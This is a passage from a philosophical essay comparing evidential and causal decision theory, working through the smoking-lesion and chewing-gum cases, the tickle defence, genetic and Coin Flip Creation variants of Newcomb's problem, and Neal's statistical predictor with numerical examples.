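| She notices no craving | 16.1% | 19.8% |

EDT now recommends chewing in both rows. The two rates from the observed comparison, 80.9% and 19.8%, are in opposite corners of this table because people with a craving who chewed were compared with people without one who abstained. Someone who knows whether she has a craving is choosing between the two risks in her own row, not between those two rates.

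Eells thought that the defence did not depend on any particular feeling. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act in a certain way only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, C the presence of the gene, and A the act of chewing. Khan sets out the argument in steps:

1. Pr(A given T and C) = Pr(A given T and not C). Once her beliefs and desires are settled, the gene makes no further difference to whether she chews.
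2. If she knows her beliefs and desires, T is certain for her and can be left out, so Pr(A given C) = Pr(A given not C).
3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so Pr(C given A) = Pr(C given not A).

The gene is then just as likely if she chews as if she doesn't. EDT gives the two possibilities the same weights for both acts, as CDT does, so only the gum's protective effect makes a difference. Philosophers call T a "metatickle". The first step also requires that the gene doesn't alter her decision rule. Eells thought a rational person would believe that any such influence is negligible compared with her training and the other causes of her rationality.

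In Jeffrey's version, which does not mention common causes, a person acts on the probabilities and desires she has at the end of deliberation, so she should judge her acts by those and not by the ones she started with. By then she has nearly decided, so Jeffrey thought she would learn almost nothing more from the act itself.

An evidentialist's deliberation may not get that far. Skyrms modelled such deliberation for Newcomb's problem, and the same reasoning applies to gum. The chooser starts undecided. Chewing looks like strong evidence of the gene, so EDT favours abstaining, and she becomes more confident that she will abstain. As she approaches certainty, the evidential link between act and gene weakens, until the two acts look equally good. Deliberation then stops, leaving her almost sure she will abstain, although according to the tickle defence she would chew.

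Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that she has no reason to stop there. Her act is still correlated with the gene, so she could learn more about herself by reflecting further. In his model, the correlation keeps shrinking as long as she deliberates, even while the two acts look equally good, and she ends up certain that she will choose the dominant act.

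As Huttegger points out, the correlation doesn't have to vanish completely. With the gum figures, though, it has to become quite small before EDT favors chewing. If her probability of carrying the gene is 54% given chewing and 46% given abstaining, she should still abstain under EDT. At 53% and 47%, she should chew. A vague suspicion that she has a craving might therefore not weaken the correlation enough.

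Eells believed the same argument leads EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky would like a version that chews gum and takes one box, but he points out that anyone who uses the tickle defence in only one of these cases must explain why.

### When the chooser does not know her own desires

The tickle defence assumes that the chooser believes the gene works through her desires and knows what those desires are. Schwarz thinks both assumptions are questionable, especially the second.

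The philosopher Bas van Fraassen challenged the first assumption with a version of the smoking case in which the gene also affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Two people might then want to smoke equally strongly and both decide to, but only the one with the gene would reliably go on to smoke. Smoking would therefore be evidence of the gene even for someone who already knew how strongly she wanted to smoke. Ahmed replies that she is choosing only whether to try to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. Schwarz accepts this answer, and it seems right, since a decision rule applies only to what is up to the chooser.

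The second assumption is harder to defend. Ahmed suggests, following the philosopher Paul Horwich, that a person who didn't know her own beliefs and desires couldn't apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz thinks this is confused. Under EDT and CDT, a person should choose the act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires. She might do that reliably without being able to say what they are, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

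Lewis had already raised the problem in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational person, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he argued that decision theory should also be able to advise a partly rational person, who may not know exactly how strong her desires are before she acts. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. This is a good reply to the complaint that EDT is hard to follow, but a weaker one to Lewis, who asked whether EDT gives good advice to someone who follows it as well as her limited self-knowledge allows.

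Ahmed suggests that the chooser may discover her desire by deliberating, because as she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will. Schwarz objects that this information comes too late. While she is still undecided, learning that she will smoke would be bad news, so EDT still counts it against smoking. Once she is certain that she will smoke, it is no longer news, but by then she has already decided, and EDT can't assign a value to abstaining because she gives it a probability of zero. Huttegger's model avoids this difficulty because the correlation fades as she deliberates, but it might not fade for someone with little insight into her own motives.

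Schwarz uses a case called Smoking Lesion 2 to show how EDT could go wrong. The chooser believes that a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. She doesn't carry the gene, but she doesn't know that. She would slightly prefer to smoke, and would much prefer not to have cancer. Since she thinks that every carrier ends up smoking, abstaining would indicate that she lacks the gene, so according to EDT she should abstain. According to CDT, she should smoke.

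The difficulty with this case is that she has to know very little about herself. She would gladly give up smoking to be free of cancer, and she believes that no carrier of the gene would. If she noticed this, she could conclude that she doesn't have the gene, and according to EDT, she should then smoke. Schwarz isn't entirely sure that his story is coherent, but the general worry doesn't depend on such an extreme example. People often misjudge how much they want something, and many psychological theories hold that unrecognised desires influence what people do.

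According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horwich objected that a person may know what she believes and wants without knowing how these produce her choice. If she doubts that she chooses by maximizing expected utility, she may still learn something about the gene from her choice, even if she knows her desires perfectly. Huttegger agrees that his reconciliation fails for someone who believes that hidden factors influence her choices, and he doesn't think this belief is irrational. He says that such a person does not see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. CDT gives her the same advice as anyone else, because it never uses the act as evidence about the gene.

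The philosopher Howard Sobel also concluded that even when the tickle defence leads EDT to the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reasons. In the gum case, for example, gum is worth chewing because it kills the bacteria, and that would be true even if the chooser had never asked herself whether she had a craving.

### Whose death rates are these?

Evidentialists can also question whether the published death rates apply to the chooser. The people in the table chewed or didn't chew out of habit, before anyone had heard of the gene, while she is deciding after reading two studies about it. To use their death rates as her own probabilities, she has to assume that these people are the right reference class, the group whose frequencies should guide her expectations about herself.

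The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* makes the point with a farmer who wants rain for his crops. Rain is more likely to have fallen on days when his lawn is wet, and he can wet the lawn by turning on the sprinklers. Only a foolish version of EDT would recommend this, because he knows that a lawn wet from sprinklers is no sign of rain. The relevant probability is that of rain given that he turned the sprinklers on.

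The post treats smoking in the same way. Not smoking because one can't stand tobacco is a sign that one lacks the gene, but quitting for fear of cancer while still enjoying it is not. If the gene explains the whole correlation, people who quit out of fear will get cancer as often as people who keep smoking. One commenter objected that EDT can't express this difference, which requires special notation for interventions. As an example, the commenter pointed out that fast sprinters often wear gold medals, but putting one on doesn't make anyone faster. Another replied that the decision to put on a medal is itself an observable event with its own probabilities, and that someone who decides to put one on is no more likely to be fast than anyone else.

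The reply seems good enough for the gum case. Suppose carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to abstain because of the studies, and equally likely to chew because of them. The chooser's probability of carrying the gene is then 0.5 whether she chews or abstains. Under EDT, as under CDT, she compares 48.5% with 55% and should chew. She needs to know only that her reason for acting is unrelated to her genes, not whether she has a craving.

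Sjölander gives a more formal reason to doubt that the statistics apply to followers of EDT. In his model of the smoking lesion, the act of someone who follows EDT or CDT depends only on her decision rule and her beliefs about the world, and the lesion affects neither. The lesion can therefore influence smoking only if the population includes people who follow neither rule, and their behaviour is no guide to whether an evidentialist's decision is evidence about her own lesion. The argument assumes that the lesion doesn't affect rules or beliefs, and Sjölander notes that one could drop this assumption.

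Someone deciding for another person faces the same question about reference classes. A commenter on the forum post described a vaccine that lowers the risk of infection in two groups of people, but seems to raise it overall because the high-risk group is much more likely to get vaccinated. A second commenter supplied numbers. High-risk people make up 20% of the population but 85% of the vaccinated. Their infection rate is 30% with the vaccine and 40% without it, while everyone else's is 9% with it and 11% without. About 27% of vaccinated people then get infected, compared with about 15% of the unvaccinated. But a parent who doesn't know which group her child will belong to should keep the probability that the child is high-risk at 20%, rather than raise it to 85% if the child is vaccinated. The child's risk of infection is then 13.2% with the vaccine and 16.8% without. With these probabilities,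 EDT recommends the vaccine.

A person's reason for acting can even reverse what the act indicates. Another forum post, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, describes an imaginary case with two genes. One gives its carriers a life expectancy of 100 years, and the other causes cancer that kills its carriers at 40 on average. Everyone has to press one of two buttons. Of those with the long-life gene, 90% press button A without thinking. Of those with the cancer gene, 10% press it because they have worked out that pressing A indicates a long life. If the genes are equally common, nine in ten of the people who press A have the long-life gene. But anyone who presses A because of this statistic must have the cancer gene.

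That post argues that such considerations don't always favour chewing gum. How well a study predicts the chooser's own case depends partly on how closely its subjects resemble people who know its results when they choose, and in some cases the resemblance might be very close. Researchers could find out by telling a new group of people about the gene, letting them think it over, and then comparing their choices with their genes. Suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers still chewed, even among committed evidentialists who had examined their own motives carefully. The chooser could no longer dismiss the statistics as a record of other people's habits, and EDT would recommend abstaining, which the post endorses. A causalist would still chew, since gum would protect her whether or not she had the gene. But a gene so closely linked to people's considered decisions would be much more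 like Newcomb's predictor than like an ordinary cause of cravings.

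## Are the medical cases and Newcomb's problem the same problem?

Many people would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem but would chew gum in Yudkowsky's story about throat abscesses. These answers seem to conflict, because the same causal diagram fits both cases. In Sjölander's diagram of the smoking lesion, the lesion affects both smoking and cancer, which in turn affect the person's utility. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives Newcomb's problem much the same structure. The chooser's disposition leads to both her choice and the prediction, which together determine how much money she gets.

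Some definitions also count the medical cases as Newcomb problems. Reuben Stern defines a Newcomb problem as one in which an option is dominant according to CDT but disfavoured by EDT. His example is "Big Tobacco's Dream", a world in which the tobacco companies' story about a gene is true.

Causalists treat the two problems consistently, since they chew gum and take both boxes. An evidentialist who accepts the statistics at face value is consistent too, because she abstains from gum and takes one box. Only people who want to chew gum and take one box need to find a difference between the two problems.

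Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems differ. They defend functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They point out that a causal decision theorist can turn a diagram of Newcomb's problem into one of the smoking lesion by renaming its parts, but a follower of FDT can't. In FDT's diagrams, the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, but the lesion does not. They illustrate the difference with calculators. Two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, even on opposite sides of the universe. But if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

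### The genetic Newcomb problem

In a 2015 forum post called *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar Oesterheld described the genetic Newcomb problem, which seems to lie between the medical cases and Newcomb's problem. In it, a study finds that most people who take both boxes in problems like this one carry a certain gene, and that one-boxers don't. The predictor looks only at the chooser's DNA. He puts the million in the opaque box if she lacks the gene and leaves it empty if she has it. She doesn't know whether she has the gene. Oesterheld matched the parts of this problem with those of the gum case.

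| Genetic Newcomb problem | Chewing gum case |
|---|---|
| The two-boxing gene | The CGTA gene |
| Taking the second box | Chewing gum |
| An extra $1,000, with or without the gene | A lower risk of death, with or without the gene |
| No million in the opaque box | A fatal throat abscess |

The predictor has no counterpart in the table, but Oesterheld thought he could leave the predictor out of the diagram because it only translates genes into money. The body similarly translates CGTA into abscesses.

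Suppose that 90% of two-boxers and 10% of one-boxers carry the gene. An evidentialist who uses these frequencies as her own probabilities calculates expected payoffs of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, the same as with a 90% reliable predictor. Under CDT, she should take both boxes.

Oesterheld presumed most of the forum's readers would take one box, and asked why the same people would chew gum. He suspected they were adding something to the medical stories, perhaps the tickle defence's assumption that they would already know from their cravings whether they had the gene. That assumption is harder to make about a two-boxing gene, because nobody knows how it works. The gene might make people find the arguments for CDT convincing, for example, or make them feel sure they don't have it.

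The readers disagreed. One had never seen any difference between the cases, and would take one box and not smoke. Several others would take one box from the original predictor but both boxes from the one who reads DNA. One of them explained the difference by imagining computer programs that all contain a constant called TMP3. Programs in which the constant is "true" tend to take one box, and the predictor looks only at the constant. This reader argued that a program that could read its own code should take both boxes whichever value it found, because its choice wouldn't affect the prediction. If the predictor instead worked out where the program's reasoning would lead, he would foresee a decision to take both boxes.

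The reader who saw no difference replied that the distinction disappears if the gene matches the choice every time. Someone with the one-boxing gene might discover that she has it and resolve to take both boxes, but something would always change her mind before she acted, and the decision would feel to her like any other.

A real gene might slightly influence which arguments people find convincing, but a nearly perfect influence is hard to believe.

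### Two possible worlds

Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), answered Oesterheld in the comments. UDT tells a person to follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned the details of her situation. Because UDT's followers all reason alike, Dai treated the choice as one about how they all behave, and compared two possible worlds.

If UDT's followers take one box, the only genes that correlate with two-boxing are those that cause compulsions or lead people to use unrelated decision procedures. If UDT's followers take both boxes, genes that lead people to follow UDT also correlate with two-boxing. Only one of these possibilities is logically consistent, but someone still working out what UDT recommends can ask which would be better.

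Dai's answer depends on how the predictor picks the gene, which Oesterheld had not fully specified. For example, 1,000 people might each have one of three genes: gene U makes 500 of them follow UDT, gene W makes 300 always take both boxes, and gene X makes 200 always take one box. The predictor picks a single gene and fills the boxes of everyone who lacks it. He might pick at random or choose the most common gene that correlates with two-boxing.

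| | UDT's followers take one box | UDT's followers take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Random gene: full boxes, on average | 667 | 667 |
| Random gene: average for UDT's followers | $666,667 | $667,667 |
| Most common two-boxing gene: full boxes | 700 | 500 |
| Most common two-boxing gene: average for UDT's followers | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor picks at random, UDT's followers have full boxes two times out of three whatever they do, so taking both boxes gains them $1,000. If he searches for a gene, their behaviour affects which one he finds. When they take one box, W is the only gene that correlates with two-boxing, so he picks W and all their boxes are full. When they take both, U also correlates with two-boxing and is more common than W, so he picks U and all their boxes are empty.

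Dai thought that people want to take one box because they imagine the predictor searching when they first read the story. He compared the gum case to the random version. One gene affects both gum chewing and the throat by coincidence, and nobody looked for genes that correlate with chewing in order to give their carriers abscesses. Followers of UDT therefore can't change who gets abscesses by giving up gum.

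Oesterheld replied that if UDT's followers take both boxes, they probably have the two-boxing gene and miss out on the million, so the world in which they take one box still seems better. Dai answered that in the random version both worlds contain the same number of full boxes, distributed in the same way.

Both of them can have a point. Suppose a follower of UDT knows that the predictor picked a gene that correlates with two-boxing. If UDT's followers take one box, that gene can only be W, so her box is full and she gets $1,000,000. If they take both, it is equally likely to be U or W, so she can expect $501,000. One-boxing looks far better in these cases, but it doesn't fill any more boxes. If UDT's followers take one box and the predictor picks U, their boxes are empty. The comparison leaves this case out because U then correlates with one-boxing. Dai's argument works if we judge a policy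 across every gene the predictor might have picked, as UDT does. An evidentialist considers only the cases that fit what she knows, so she can still take one box.

Dai in effect made an imposed-rule comparison. He changed what all of UDT's followers do, left everyone's genes the same and counted the full boxes. Oesterheld's reply relied on the evidence that a person's choice gives about her own genes. He added that EDT, too, recommends chewing if CGTA does not influence someone's final decision in the gum problem.

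### The Coin Flip Creation problem

In his 2017 post *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Johannes Treutlein tried to remove the uncertainty about how the gene works. He imagined a perfectly trustworthy being that flipped a coin before creating the chooser. If the coin landed heads, the being created her so that she would take one box in this problem, and put $1 million in the opaque box. If it landed tails, the being created her so that she would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. She doesn't know how the coin landed or how the being ensured her choice. It may have given her EDT or CDT as her decision rule, or added one fixed instruction to an ordinary human brain.

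Treutlein argues that she should take one box, because she can then be certain that the coin landed heads and that she will receive a million dollars. If she takes both, she can be certain that the opaque box is empty. The advice would be the same if the correlation were weaker but still strong enough. The coin is related to her choice and her winnings in the same way that the gene is related to smoking and cancer. Treutlein therefore thinks that EDT also gives the right advice in the medical cases, as long as the chooser still learns something new about the gene from her act.

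The coin affected each person's act only through the way the being made her, and nothing she does now can change how it landed. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. Treutlein thinks decision theories like FDT would also recommend this, because the coin is not a copy or a prediction of anyone's reasoning.

In a second version, the being creates the chooser in the same way but then simulates her decision, and fills the opaque box only if the simulated chooser takes one box. The correlation and the winnings are the same as before, yet Treutlein expects UDT to recommend one-boxing here, and finds it odd that the best choice should change. But the versions do differ, because if someone created after tails had somehow taken one box, the simulation in the second version would have shown this and her box would have been full, while in the original it would still have been empty.

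Many people say the chooser has no choice to make, since the being has already determined what she will do. Treutlein answers that physics determines everyone's choices, and people still have to deliberate because they don't know what they will decide. This is a good reply if the being gave her a decision rule, since she then weighs reasons like anyone else. It is less convincing if the being gave her a fixed instruction that no argument could override, because advice would be useless to her.

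One commenter raised a different objection with a story about three gurus, who teach orphans CDT, EDT and a rule of the FDT family respectively. The being flips its coin until it has three heads children and three tails children, and gives each guru one of each. Whatever the guru teaches, the heads child takes one box and the tails child takes both. The EDT guru's tails child tries to take one box but mysteriously takes both. Each pair therefore averages $500,500, so the wealth of the heads children does not count in EDT's favor.

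Treutlein replied that if the gurus could change how the children decide, the correlation would disappear and it would be a different problem. If they couldn't, the being might have made the tails children unable to find EDT convincing. If it did, EDT's followers would all be rich and CDT's followers all poor, but the coin would explain this, just as eye colour explains the wealth gap in Bluecomb. An evidentialist can reply that, unlike Blue, the chooser doesn't know which type she is, so her act is still evidence about the coin.

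Treutlein himself makes a related point. If the coin creates equal numbers of heads and tails copies of the chooser, and she cares about all of them equally, she should be indifferent between one box and two, because half of the copies will be rich whatever she does. Her choice only reveals which half she belongs to. An evidentialist who cares only about her own money still has a reason to take one box, but she can't claim that more people would be rich if everyone agreed with her.

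### Should patients act on confounded correlations?

Another commenter thought Treutlein's conclusion would be dangerous in medicine. Patients who followed it would apparently choose treatments based on confounded correlations, which a common cause partly or wholly produces, instead of on the treatments' effects. A patient who gave up gum for this reason would lose the gum's protection. The commenter also objected that the argument could be reversed. Treutlein starts from a verdict about an imaginary perfect predictor and extends it to medicine. Someone else could start from the verdict that patients should choose the treatment that works, and reject EDT because it implies otherwise. The commenter asked for a demonstration that EDT benefits patients when no such predictor is involved.

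This is a fair complaint about relying on the Coin Flip Creation problem, which is unlike any decision a patient has ever faced. But EDT doesn't recommend that patients act on every correlation they read about. Treutlein agrees that EDT would recommend smoking if the people in the study had followed a different decision rule or hadn't heard of the results.

Medical researchers deal with confounding by intervening. In Schwarz's example, people who take a certain substance have less of a certain disease, but only because they also tend to exercise more. If experimenters pay a random group to take the substance, taking it no longer indicates that a person exercises, and the correlation should disappear. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), proposed that much of the dispute between evidentialists and causalists is about whether to treat an act as an ordinary event or as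 an intervention. On their view, the two sides can share a formula for expected utility. An intervention breaks the link between an act and its usual causes, so anyone who sees her choice as an intervention should chew gum and take both boxes.

Schwarz explains that defenders of this proposal can't simply assume that every free choice is an intervention. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser's disposition fully determines her act, and the predictor makes mistakes only because he has imperfect evidence about that disposition. Her act has no independent cause, yet she still has to decide. In another version, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them.

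Even a true intervention can be evidence about the outcome if the chooser is unsure which causal theory is right. In an example that Schwarz develops from Stern's work, she gives two theories a probability of 0.5 each. According to one, a certain intervention and a certain outcome each have a probability of 0.9. According to the other, each has a probability of 0.1. Both theories say that the intervention and the outcome are independent, and she starts with a probability of 0.5 for the outcome. If she learns that the intervention has occurred, the theory with the higher figures becomes 90% likely:

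Pr(outcome given intervention) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A causalist would not want this rise from 0.5 to 0.82 to affect her choice, since she can't influence which theory is true. Schwarz concludes that she should weight the theories by the probabilities she gives them now, as Lewis's version of CDT does. She then no longer needs to treat her act as an intervention. Drawing better diagrams therefore doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT.

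### Does the correlation hold for people who reason as you do?

An ordinary diagram of a common cause has one arrow from the gene to the act. That arrow could stand for a craving, a reflex, a taste for certain arguments or a decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses diagrams with a second layer of variables to represent such mechanisms, including the chooser's decision rule. These diagrams can therefore distinguish a predictor who responds to the rule from one who responds to the decision.

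For an evidentialist, the mechanism matters because it affects whether the correlation would still hold given what she knows about her own deliberation. Neal makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that, given her choice, nothing else the chooser knows should change her estimate of the probability that the predictor was right. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she must still think he has a 90% chance of being right about her, even if she hated her decision theory course, felt an early inclination to take one box, and just remembered Nozick's arguments for taking both.

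Yudkowsky's gum story has no such condition. An evidentialist can therefore chew gum and take one box without contradiction if she has good reason to think the gene doesn't predict the choices of people who reason as she does.

Her case for taking one box also depends on whether the predictor can foresee careful reasoning. One of Oesterheld's readers, who would normally take one box, said he would take both if everyone tested so far had chosen on impulse and the predictor was judging only their impulses. Another reader thought that a gene with a correlation of around 70% would probably not predict his own choice, since he expected to be among the exceptions. If the correlation were 99.9%, he would have to conclude that genes shape the details of reasoning far more than he had believed, and he might then treat the case as a real Newcomb problem.

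Some people who take one box in Newcomb's problem need more reason to do so than a correlation that persists after reflection. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the correlation is perfect and reflection would not weaken it. But a commenter who follows FDT would still take both boxes, because the coin's result doesn't depend on what any decision procedure recommends.

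## Does it matter how the predictor makes its predictions?

Most versions of Newcomb's problem leave the predictor's method unexplained. Neal thinks the dispute has lasted so long because this gives people nothing concrete to apply their common sense to. He describes two predictors in detail, one that uses ordinary statistics about groups of people and one that runs a simulation of the chooser's thoughts. He argues that CDT gives the right advice in both cases, which is to take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics, but only the opaque box if the predictor uses a simulation.

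### How accurate must the predictor be?

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The EDT sums are then:

V(one box) = 1,000,000R

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

EDT favours one-boxing when 1,000,000R is greater than 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005.

The threshold is so low because the possible million is a thousand times the sure $1,000. Someone who takes one box gives up $1,000 for certain, so under EDT one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of a full box by more than one in a thousand. With a predictor who is right 51% of the time, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. If the large prize were only $10,000, the threshold would be 55%.

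Nozick thought the predictor had to be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if he were right only 60% of the time. Neal suspects that many people would still take one box. EDT recommends doing so, since the expected payoff at 60% accuracy is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. Ordinary statistics may be enough for a predictor to reach that accuracy.

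### A predictor who uses statistics

Groups of people differ on average in nearly every habit, from eating popcorn to playing backgammon, so they very probably also differ in how often they take one box. Neal's first predictor exploits such differences:

1. He sorts people into categories using facts he can easily discover. In one example, he records whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cm³. The answers define 16 categories.
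2. He samples the population to find out how common each category is.
3. He measures how often people in each category take one box. He can't rely on asking them, because people often act differently in a real situation. Instead, he puts a sample of them through what they believe is a genuine Newcomb problem, and bribes witnesses to vouch for an accuracy he doesn't yet have.
4. He checks whether the results would let him achieve the accuracy he claimed. If they wouldn't, he makes a lower claim to a new sample, and repeats this until the claim is one he can live up to.
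5. He then runs the problem for real. The first participants may still need false evidence of his accuracy, but later ones can rely on his actual record.

The scheme would be expensive and dishonest, but it needs no new technology. The table shows one of Neal's numerical examples, scaled to 1,000 people.

| | Category A | Category B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |

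If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both groups, he can forecast one-boxing for everyone in category B and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of category A, which makes him right 77% of the time for each. In another example, which has three categories, the highest equal accuracy he can achieve is 70.7%. In a third, where 90% of people belong to a category whose members never one-box, it is 94.1%.

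Neal calculated these accuracies from invented proportions, so they show what a predictor could do if people differed in these ways. A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky provides a little real evidence. After several dozen other choices, they gave 40 people a Newcomb problem with 20 points in one box and possibly 250 in the other, and told them that a computer program had predicted their decision from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but 65% took one box. The researchers later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. But the threshold for those prizes was 54%, so a real program could have been considerably less accurate and still good enough.

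### What the participant knows

Sometimes an evidentialist's choice gives her no further evidence about the box, given everything else she knows. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) imagine a game show whose oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she could have predicted this, since she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that the oracle knows it too. Her answer screens off her choice from the contents of the opaque box, so EDT also tells her to take both.

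But a participant may not know her own category, for example if the categories depend on something like brain volume. In that case, if she has no other relevant information, she should think the predictor has exactly his advertised chance of being right about her.

Even if she knows her category, she may not know how its members choose. Her own choice is then evidence about that. If she takes one box, she should raise her estimate of how many people in her category take one box, and therefore also the probability that the predictor expected her to take one. Neal calculated how confident she should be in a predictor with an overall accuracy of 70%, if there are two categories and she starts with no idea how people in either category choose.

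| What she knows about herself | Probability that he is right about her |
|---|---|
| Her category contains half the population | 70% |
| Her category contains 80% of the population | 72% |
| Her category contains 20% of the population | 63% |
| Her category contains half the population, and she has a private trait that 80% of people share | 73% |
| Her category contains half the population, and she has a private trait that 20% of people share | 56% |

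The private trait is something the predictor doesn't use, such as having read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while deliberating. If the trait is rare, her choice is weaker evidence of what was predicted, because the predictor's success with other people is a less reliable guide to its accuracy with her. But her choice is still some evidence, because she doesn't know how people with that trait tend to choose. Every figure in the table is above 50.05%, so EDT recommends one-boxing in every row.

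Real people know far more about themselves than their height and birthplace. Someone who thinks of an argument for two-boxing that seems to her rare and clever may doubt that a predictor could have foreseen it from those two facts. The predictor can make such doubt less likely by keeping the categories secret, because she then can't tell whether she is unusual for her category. Neal concedes that only an experiment could show whether this would work. For his purposes, it is enough that people can imagine it working without imagining anything fantastic.

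### Do real Newcomb problems exist?

Like Ahmed, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that anyone will ever face Newcomb's problem. He argued in 2018 that none of the real-life examples proposed by then was genuine. He challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal offers his statistical predictor as an answer.

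This seems a good answer, but Neal's scenario needs a population in which people try to reason well and some of them make mistakes. If every participant were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice and there would be nothing to predict. The philosophers who have argued about the problem since 1969 are such a population, because whichever side is right, the other is mistaken.

Schwarz suggests a simpler case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. An experimenter offers someone a visible $10 and an opaque box that may contain $1,000, with the winnings going to charity. He tells her that she has just taken a pill that stops new memories from forming, that she faced the same choice under the same pill yesterday, and that he filled the box today only if she took only the opaque box then. She has watched him correctly predict other people's choices this way. Schwarz thinks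 many people would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. His story doesn't have to be true, and the other subjects could be paid actors, because what she should do depends only on her beliefs. Schwarz also doubts that realism is very important, provided that people can clearly understand the situation.

### One prediction for everyone

Neal uses what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem to persuade one-boxers to take both boxes from the statistical predictor. In this problem, the predictor studies a sample of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, to find out what most of them do, and then makes a single prediction for everyone. He fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and nobody's if most take both. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is.

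Someone who has no other information starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability. If she regards herself as a typical Torontonian, taking one box is evidence that most people do:

Pr(most take one box, given that she does) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the probability that most people do is 0.8. Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $201,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

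But two-boxers in Toronto are always richer than one-boxers there, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against the one-boxers. If the boxes are full, two-boxers have $1,001,000 and one-boxers have $1,000,000. If the boxes are empty, two-boxers have $1,000 and one-boxers have nothing.

An evidentialist could reply by pooling several cities. If 80% of people take one box in one city and 20% do in another of the same size, one-boxers average $800,000 across both cities and two-boxers average $201,000, as in the EDT sums. This observed comparison favours one-boxing only because most one-boxers live in the city with full boxes.

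Neal thinks some everyday choices have this impersonal form. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ahmed accepts versions of it as realistic Newcomb problems, because each player may treat her own choice as evidence of the other's. Neal replies that one player's choice no more predicts the other's than it predicts the choice of anyone else of the same type.

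In another example, Neal imagines a self-interested woman who supports the liberal candidate in a large election. She is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as she does, and that other people don't. Her voting would therefore be evidence of high turnout among conscientious people, most of whom support the conservative candidate. Under EDT, she should stay at home even if voting takes almost no time or effort. That might also be true under CDT, but only because one vote is very unlikely to change the result.

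### Must an evidentialist agree?

Neal's argument for two-boxing starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the woman should smoke. That case has only two possibilities, since she either has the lesion or doesn't. With a statistical predictor, the common causes might be books, religion, relatives or schooling, and nobody could list them all. Neal suspects that this complexity confuses people. He thinks a participant who knew exactly how her choice was connected to the prediction would clearly see that she should take both boxes. Since she should take both whatever the connections are, he argues, she should also take both when she doesn't know what they are.

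An evidentialist can reject this argument, which is the dominance argument with sets of causal connections as the states. It assumes that she can ignore what her choice indicates about those connections, but taking one box is evidence that they led the predictor to fill it. Ahmed makes a similar reply to the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined a test that could reveal the gene a predictor had relied on, and so what was in the box. The chooser would take both boxes after either result, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that she faces a different problem once she has seen the result, because her choice is then no longer evidence about what is in the box.

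This reply raises a problem. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable, and the chooser is almost sure that without a test she would take one box. She then thinks the probability that the box is full is nearly 0.9. Under EDT, taking one box untested is worth $900,000, while taking the test and then both boxes is worth nearly $901,000 minus the fee. If deciding to take the test is no evidence about the box, she should pay several hundred dollars for it, even though she would take both boxes whatever it showed. Neal thinks such a purchase is clearly irrational.

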